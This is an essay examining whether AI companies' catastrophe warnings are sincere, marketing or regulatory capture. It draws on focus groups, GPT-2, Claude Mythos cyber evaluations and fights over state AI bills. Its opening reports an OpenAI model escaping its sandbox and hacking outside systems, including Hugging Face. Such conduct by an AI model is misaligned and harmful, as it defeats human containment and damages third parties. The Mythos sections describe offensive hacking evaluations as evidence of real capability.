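Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

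Engagious recommends a script that starts with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moves to the break-in, possible catastrophes and finally regulation. The proposed rules include testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. They would also let states pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the policies kept their support even though the executives failed to convince conservatives.

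Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to regulation in general. They also worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

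Participants were sceptical of optimistic messages too. Engagious also tested a script that argued against the safety case and promised large gains in health, food production and the economy. Many participants did not believe these claims, or the idea that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious describes the script as full of weak arguments, so a stronger one might have been more convincing.

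Conservatives' change of mind is what one would expect if they had discounted the executives' warnings. People who don't trust an executive have little reason to believe his prediction, but others can investigate a break-in. However, Engagious doesn't report that conservatives mentioned money or publicity when they rejected the first script. They may have disliked the three men, or thought that a forecast is weaker evidence than something that has already happened. They might also have rejected the script if three unpaid professors had replaced the executives.

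The tests can't separate these explanations, because Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them, and instead claimed that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* in response. That acknowledgement is itself an admission of weakness and may have won some of them over.

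There was no control group in August that heard the July script. Focus groups are usually small, and Engagious doesn't report the size of these groups or their scores. It also doesn't name a client. It wanted to find a script that would build support for safety rules, and "sizable" is its own description of the new script's effect.

### Experiments that vary only the messenger

A better test would give people the same message and randomly vary who delivers it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) did this with 2,142 American adults. Some read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. Others read that AI in every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. Half the readers of each text were told that the information came from a scientist or a scientific study, and half that it came from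 a news article. A control group read nothing.

The content of the text affected people's views far more than its source did. On a scale from -100 to 100, where higher numbers meant that AI would be better for the environment, the control group averaged 8.5. The negative text lowered the score by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the source made a significant difference to only one, whether people preferred a fridge with AI, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance.

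The negative text was only about energy, but it also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general. A warning about one harm, even one in an ordinary news report, can apparently affect people's view of the technology as a whole.

Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar result from Rebecca Hafner and colleagues, who in 2019 varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was when households chose a heating system. The messenger made no difference either, but the wording of the message did.

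The experiment was a limited test of the concern about motives, because readers had little reason to think that either the scientist or the journalist would profit from what they said about AI's electricity use. The versions also differed by only a few words and a link. None of the messengers was an AI company, which would be the most relevant comparison here. Researchers could attribute the same warning to an AI executive, an academic and a campaigner, tell some readers what each stood to gain, and ask separately whether the speaker was sincere and whether the danger was real.

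## The argument that danger sells the product

People who think that warnings help AI companies mostly argue that a machine able to end civilisation would have to be extremely powerful, and that power is what these companies sell. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can "surely handle some work emails". He also argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because investors would otherwise have no reason to give them so much capital.

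### Criti-hype, hype and lying

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech introduced the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was writing mainly about scholars, journalists and film-makers, who in his view believed the technology industry's boasts and presented them as bad news. For instance, the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma* portrayed social media as able to steer its users almost at will, which is roughly what the platforms were telling advertisers.

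Horning says in *The postman always rings twice* that such critics promote the technology "inadvertently", so criti-hype in this sense needs no hidden motive. Others use the word more harshly. Vice introduced a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea by remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who was not selling anything but worried that emotion-recognition software would help governments pick out dissidents in public places. Sharma argues that no software can do what the makers of these systems promise, and that the senator was therefore repeating a false sales claim. A ban on using the software at protests would leave employers free to screen job applicants with it, and might help sales by suggesting that it works.

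Ordinary hype makes a product sound better than it is. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes Adriana Placani's definition of AI hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) is stricter and counts any claim about what an AI system can do as hype unless sound experiments or theory support it. Many forecasts of extinction and of cancer cures would probably fail that test.

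Whether a claim is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. A founder who sincerely overrates his model is hyping it but not lying, and a critic who believes him and is horrified is engaging in equally sincere criti-hype. If the founder privately thinks the model is mediocre but calls it dangerous, he is lying, even if it later turns out to be dangerous.

A warning is criti-hype only if it accepts an inflated claim. If a model can do what the warning describes, the term doesn't apply, however much money the speaker makes. Someone who accuses an AI company of criti-hype therefore has to examine both its finances and what its models can do.

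### From a benefit to a purpose

The argument that companies use danger to sell has four steps:

1. To say that a technology is dangerous is to say that it is powerful.
2. Investors and business customers pay for power.
3. AI companies know this.
4. So AI companies issue warnings in order to sell.

Only some dangers imply that an AI is powerful. An AI that could seize control of a power grid would have to be very capable, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is dangerous because it is inaccurate. The computer scientist Cal Newport misses this difference in *Dear AI Companies* when he compares AI companies to an imagined Ford that announces its pickup trucks might burst into flames, which nobody would take as a boast. One of his readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies hid the harm their products did, which makes sense because warming the climate doesn't make petrol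 more appealing to buyers.

A danger can hurt sales even if it makes the product seem powerful. A bank that buys an AI agent wants it to follow instructions, so a developer's warning that "we may lose control of it" gives the bank a reason not to buy.

It is easier to show that investors and businesses pay for powerful AI than that warnings make them pay more. Axios thought that describing AI as immensely powerful and even dangerous was an effective way to raise money, because it implied that only a few companies could build it safely. After an initial free period, Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos as for its best public model at the time. But companies may have been paying for what Mythos did in tests, and might have paid the same if Anthropic had never called it dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra money, if any, the warning earned Anthropic.

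Company heads have noticed the possible benefit, since Altman has accused a rival of exploiting it, but they don't all believe in it. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic had based its story on fear, restriction and the belief that a small elite should be in charge of AI. She added, "Our positive message will win over time," according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. She apparently thought fear was the weaker pitch. Anthropic was then reporting annualised revenue of $30 billion against OpenAI's $25 billion, but Dresser disputed Anthropic's accounting, and its sales had many causes besides its message.

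Even if warnings bring in money and every AI company knows it, that doesn't show that companies warn in order to make money. A surgeon earns a fee from each operation she recommends, but most patients still accept that she recommends operations because people are ill. Evidence that she operates for money would include operations that patients didn't need, or advice that changed with her fees. For an AI company, similar evidence would be a warning that its own test results didn't support, or an internal document showing that the company planned the warning as publicity.

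In a weaker version of the argument, investors may prefer founders who talk as if their product will change history, for better or worse. Those founders then get the money and attention, and alarming talk spreads through the industry without anyone choosing it as a sales technique. Serazio's phrase "intentional or not" allows for this version, which is much easier to defend than the claim that the warnings are meant to sell. But it is no longer a charge of covert promotion, which requires a hidden intention to promote.

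### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of plausible prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It therefore released only a much smaller version. It called this decision an experiment and said it was "not sure" the decision was right.

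Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that many academics complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to keep it back except to generate media hype. He disagreed with the first complaint, since every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by the model.

He was undecided whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2. He estimated that another organisation could reproduce it for about $100,000, though this would probably take at least a couple of months. The delay would give people some time to prepare, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government from running a disinformation campaign, and it would keep the tool from people trying to build defences.

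His estimate was about right. By August, Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, had recreated GPT-2 as an open model. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

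OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI knew of no extremists who had done so.

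The warning about GPT-2 was therefore premature. OpenAI overestimated how much trouble the model could cause, but it was right about the kind of misuse. In 2024 it reported that covert influence operations were using its much stronger models. Critics who called GPT-2 harmless in 2019 judged that model more accurately than they judged where the technology was heading.

The evidence about motive is mixed. GPT-2 was not for sale, but publicity could still help OpenAI, which created a for-profit arm to raise capital less than a month after the announcement. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and releasing the model in four stages brought repeated press coverage. But a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to let outsiders study the model, or to publish findings that made its original caution look excessive.

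### Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD.

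Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would have to pay.

From a marketing point of view, this was a free trial for some of the largest technology buyers in the world. But Anthropic had few obvious alternatives, because these organisations write much of the software that everyone else depends on. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction reasonable in a post that day, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

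Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported that Altman called Anthropic's message "fear-based marketing". By the end of the month he had announced that OpenAI would release its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to "critical cyber defenders", who had to apply and prove their credentials. La Opinión's *OpenAI hace lo mismo que criticó* (2026) noted one difference, that OpenAI was starting with hundreds of users and planned to admit thousands. OpenAI described the model as its most permissive for authorised security work, with stricter checks on who could use it.

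The change was smaller than it looked, because OpenAI was already restricting some of its security tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* dates OpenAI's "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme to February, two months before Altman's remark. Altman may have objected to how loudly Anthropic announced its restriction, or how few people it let in, rather than to restricting access at all.

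OpenAI's decision makes it more likely that the danger was real, since a competitor with a strong incentive to dismiss it took similar precautions. The decision would also make sense if both companies had learned that an exclusive, slightly alarming product attracts attention. Altman's accusation could still be true despite his inconsistency.

### What later tests of Mythos showed

Outsiders could check much of what Anthropic had said. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran Mythos on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed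 an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Mythos could not finish the institute's other simulation, "Cooling Tower". Both simulated networks lacked active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version a month later. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

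*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. One was exploiting a known flaw, which means turning it into a working attack, and Epoch AI found a clear jump in this skill. It combined about fifteen sets of tests and put Mythos seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos.

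The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

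In July, Mythos and one researcher attacked HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers, who were best placed to dispute the claim, withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one at risk, but the withdrawal makes it difficult to describe the claim as inflated.

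The security firm VulnCheck made a different criticism. In November it reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. That is a serious problem for Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos is dangerous. If most of the unrepaired flaws are trivial, Anthropic oversold its discoveries, but if many are serious, attackers with a similar model have thousands of targets.

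Anthropic had predicted that other developers would soon have comparable models. On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network was hardened but still had no active defenders.

The warning about Mythos was thus largely accurate, at least about the model's ability to turn flaws into attacks. The journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, went further in Platformer and took the model's discoveries as evidence that AI chief executives "were being honest" about new risks. But an accurate warning can still be intended as marketing, since any competent marketer would prefer a true claim to a false one, especially if customers can test it.

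The results showed that Mythos was not ordinary, so Anthropic had sufficient reason to warn people whether or not it also wanted publicity. This removes one kind of evidence for a hidden motive. If Mythos had turned out to be ordinary, the coming share sale would have been an obvious explanation for the exaggeration.

The warning may also have cost Anthropic sales. In June the US Commerce Department effectively banned its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by blocking foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that David Sacks blamed Amodei, who Sacks said had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".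 Any lost sales would be evidence that the warning was sincere only if Anthropic could have foreseen them, and it probably did not expect the ban.

### Companies that warn and companies that play danger down

Several founders of AI companies worried about AI before they had AI products to sell. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei took part in a recorded discussion of superintelligence in 2013. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

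A sceptic can reply that Altman was already one of the best-connected investors in Silicon Valley, and that fear of AI soon helped OpenAI attract donors and researchers. That may be fair to say of Altman, but it is harder to see what a doctoral student hoped to sell. Someone could also sincerely hold a belief in 2008 and repeat it more loudly in 2026 because it had become useful. A critic who argues this accepts that the belief is sincere and objects to how loudly it is repeated.

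It may be no coincidence that the people who fear AI most are often the ones building it. In 2010, most people did not expect AI to become extremely powerful. Anyone who did had reason both to fear it and to start a company. That expectation could explain both the warnings and the companies, so the founders need not have invented the warnings to help their companies.

Newport thinks the companies' conduct shows that they don't believe their own warnings. If they believed their products might cause enormous harm, he argues, the only moral response would be to stop and to try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are enriching their shareholders by frightening millions of people. But he doesn't account for people who believe in the danger and also think that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway. He mentions this justification only to mock it, and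 it is certainly convenient for a founder to believe. Still, someone who did believe it would keep building and warning, so doing both doesn't prove that the fear is fake.

Leaders of many of the largest technology companies have played down the dangers of AI, which counts against the argument that danger sells it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, told *The New Yorker* that year that he had never worried about the technology.

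The usual reply is that these companies have other products and plenty of cash, while a start-up has to persuade investors to fund years of losses. If so, AI companies should warn less as they grow. Altman fits this prediction fairly well. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at his house, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Amodei doesn't fit it at all. He wrote that "humanity needs to wake up" in January 2026, a month before Anthropic raised $30 billion, and he was still warning in September, when the company was one of the most valuable in the world.

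People can also find a selfish motive when a company reassures the public about AI. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows AI development, and Microsoft wants its customers to feel comfortable. If both warnings and reassurance count as marketing, the theory fits whatever a company says, so we can't infer a company's motive from which one it chooses.

### Frightened customers and forbidden fruit

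Fear might attract investors but drive away the public. Before Altman's remark, an NBC News poll had found that only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, as Axios reported, and several AI chief executives said privately that they feared a movement to ban the technology. Axios later cited a figure of 48 data centre projects, worth over $150 billion, blocked or delayed in 2025. Talk of extinction is probably not the only cause, since people also object to data centres because of electricity bills and noise. But a company that depends on data centres has little to gain from making the people who live near them more afraid of its industry.

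AI companies seem to choose themes other than danger when they advertise to consumers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency. In some, AI organised a book club or helped to write a child's fan letter. He sees the commercials and the doomsday talk as parts of one sales effort to get people to adopt AI. But the commercials could equally suggest that the people who market AI to the public don't think fear works.

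One experiment suggests that a warning can make something more attractive. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack asked people how much they wanted to watch different television programmes. Warning labels made violent programmes more appealing, while labels that only described the content raised interest less. The likely explanation is reactance, the wish to do something because someone seems to be restricting it.

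This probably applies more to restricted models than to warnings about extinction. Anthropic denied most of the world access to Mythos, which must have made some people want it more. According to La Opinión, an unauthorised group reportedly got access. But a warning that AI may kill everyone doesn't forbid the listener anything, and the harm would also reach people who had never used AI.

The experiment also measured interest in violent films, which are a cheap and familiar form of entertainment. Violence is part of what their viewers want, but few companies buy business software because it is dangerous. Anthropic's most important customers have lawyers and security staff, who may respond to a warning label by asking for a discount or a guarantee.

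### Security vendors who sell the cure

Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. The computer industry has long used the term FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, for selling through fear. The engineer Gene Amdahl popularised the phrase in the 1970s to describe how IBM's salespeople discouraged customers from buying his machines.

Some businesses that sell through fear are frauds. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Brett Stone-Gross and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of three criminal businesses whose programs displayed invented infections and then asked for money to remove them. Only around 2% of installations led to a sale, but the businesses took in more than $130 million in total. Established companies have been accused of similar tactics. In 2019 the retailer Office Depot and its supplier Support.com agreed to pay $35 million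 after the US Federal Trade Commission accused them of using a fake computer scan to sell repairs. The commission said the scan reported signs of malware whenever a customer had ticked a box for a common complaint, such as a slow computer.

Honest methods can also produce frightening numbers, which a vendor can then quote in good faith. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that estimates of cybercrime losses can depend on a handful of answers. If one person in a survey of 1,000 reports losing $50,000, scaling the results up to 200 million people turns that single answer into $10 billion of the national total.

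Fear doesn't work equally well on every buyer. In *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors* (2010), Allen Johnston and Merrill Warkentin showed people at a university a message about spyware and the software that removes it. How much the message affected their intention to protect themselves depended partly on whether they thought the software would work and whether they felt able to use it.

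Frontier developers that warn of extinction differ from antivirus vendors, because a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT doesn't protect anyone from superintelligence. Mythos is much closer to antivirus software, because Anthropic said that models like it would soon help attackers and offered Mythos as the defence. Altman's phrase fits that offer better than it fits most AI risk warnings, although the threat was real in this case.

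Other companies in the dispute over Mythos also had something to sell. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm and Glasswing partner, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised trial attacks) in under three weeks, which is both useful information and good publicity for its products. Among the sceptics, the start-up AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding flaws, claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. VulnCheck, another sceptic, sells information about vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute and the maintainers of curl had no competing product but still disagreed about how impressive Mythos was, mainly because the institute tested it on poorly defended networks and the maintainers on some of the most carefully checked code in the world.

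## The argument that warnings serve political ends

A company that warns about AI may want favorable laws as well as sales. Critics make two nearly opposite accusations about this. One is that AI companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that hurt their rivals. The other is that they talk about a future catastrophe to avoid rules on the harm their products do now. A company could attempt both by asking for strict rules on the models its rivals may build and none on the products it already sells. But anyone who makes both accusations should specify which rules the company wanted and which it was trying to avoid.

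### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how sincere campaigners can help bring it about. He recalled joining a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that companies did not always oppose expensive rules and some were afraid he would get rid of them.

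He concluded that businesses often want protection from competitors and new technology, and that a carefully written rule can provide it. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they worried about alcohol. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for a day. The regulators were content too, since the rule was easy to administer.

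The Baptists and the bootleggers don't have to meet or even like each other. The Baptists have no hidden motive, and the bootleggers can leave the lobbying to them. The theory also doesn't imply that alcohol is harmless. To apply it to AI, a critic has to name a rule and show who would profit from it.

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, divided supporters of AI regulation into Baptists and bootleggers in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023). He described the Baptists as true believers who would pass a lie-detector test. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify. In his view the bootleggers usually win, using the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

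His main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another banking crisis. He said that the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 had since become much larger, and argued from this that the big banks had taken over the reform. But banks can grow for many reasons, and he did not show that they would have grown less without the Act.

Andreessen was also vague about who the bootleggers of AI were. On a podcast that summer he said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", but Fortune (2023) reported that his firm declined to say which companies he meant. He was more specific about researchers and campaigners, writing that anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger. This stretches Yandle's idea, in which a bootlegger profits from the rule itself. A researcher with a grant to study AI risk profits from the concern,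 and might lose the grant if a law solved the problem. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as proof and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some dangers.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in the start-ups he wants to protect. It could gain as much from an absence of rules as bootleggers gain when bars must close on Sundays. His test for researchers would therefore disqualify him too, though that doesn't make him wrong about cartels. *The Precautionary Empire*, an article by the firm, still uses "baptists and bootleggers" to explain why the firm runs its own political programme.

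### Altman's licensing proposal

Andreessen's best example came from a Senate hearing three weeks before he wrote his essay. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told the hearing that an American or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), suggested licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers would have to test these models before release, include outsiders in the testing, and publish the results.

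Critics replied that Altman wanted a moat, business jargon for protection from competitors. A memo apparently leaked from Google was titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* linked the memo to Altman's testimony, which it interpreted as a request for Congress to protect OpenAI from open-source rivals. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, which was known for its open models, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat", according to an article by an AI researcher in The Conversation.

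Altman answered that he wanted to leave small companies alone. *Should AI Development Require a License* quotes him as saying that "regulatory capture is bad" and that regulators "shouldn't mess with models below the threshold".

This answers only part of the objection. A start-up that builds accounting software would never need a licence, but licensing the most capable models would still affect the competitors that OpenAI has most reason to fear, because a company trying to overtake it would need a licence as soon as its model was good enough to do so. How much this would hold them back depends on what the agency requires and how quickly it decides. A company that can pay to train such a model can probably also pay to test it, but it might not survive a two-year wait for approval.

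Altman's later conduct doesn't look like a plan to shut out competitors through regulation. Ryan Calo, a law professor, pointed out in Undark in 2023 that Altman had also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if its rules became too burdensome. In May 2025 he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency. OpenAI had at least as many rivals by then, so shutting them out would have been no less valuable to it. Perhaps he had decided that a licence would cost OpenAI too much, or that Washington was no longer receptive to the idea. The reversal makes a long-term strategy of regulatory capture less likely, but it also raises doubts about how strongly he had believed in the danger.

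### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic became the target of the accusation. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature".

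David Sacks responded on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic.

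A week later, Amodei (2025) gave the company's full answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

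The exemption is the better of these two answers. Sacks's word "startups" covers both companies that pay to use Claude, which are Anthropic's customers, and companies that train their own models, which compete with it. Anthropic could want more customers and still want fewer competitors.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when Sacks repeated the charge on the podcast he co-hosts. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks said that any AI regulator would become a "DMV for AI", like the state offices that issue American driving licences, with models waiting in long queues for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

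Kahn disagrees with him, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he accepts that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison favors regulators a little, since a restaurant doesn't have to wait for approval each time it changes the menu. But most of the disputed laws don't require developers to wait for approval either.

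### What the companies did about actual bills

If warnings are part of a regulatory capture strategy, large AI companies should support the resulting bills, and those bills should hurt small companies. Legislators have written enough bills to test this prediction.

California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Anthropic cautiously supported it in August 2024, after legislators made changes that the company had helped shape. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill but signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder reported that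 Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and that OpenAI had reportedly used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The fight over it spread to an election. According to the New York Times' *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, a political committee called Leading the Future spent $6 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, and a committee backed partly by Anthropic executives spent more than $3 million supporting him.

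Federal pre-emption means that Congress overrides state laws. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without putting any federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

| Measure | Effect on smaller companies | Support | Opposition or resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Exempts developers of cheaper models | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
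| SB 53, California, 2025 | Exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from its main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI, reportedly |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Exempts companies with revenue under $500 million | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had narrowed it | Leading the Future, through its campaign against Bores |
| Ten-year freeze on state laws, 2025 | Frees companies of every size from state rules | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, through lobbyists; Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |

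Most of the largest companies in this table, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047. This is evidence against Andreessen's theory that big companies want regulation to keep competitors out. *Microsoft and a16z set aside differences* describes how the leaders of Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz jointly appealed against AI regulation, apparently with SB 1047 in mind, a year after Andreessen had warned about big companies' motives.

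Anthropic is the exception, so Sacks's charge against it deserves a separate test. The law's thresholds are a serious problem for that charge because they exempt small companies. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would not need what Andreessen called "fleets of lawyers" to comply.

Amodei slightly overstated the exemption. Under SB 53, any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power has to publish a short report about the model and disclose serious incidents, whatever its revenue. But few start-ups could afford that much computing power.

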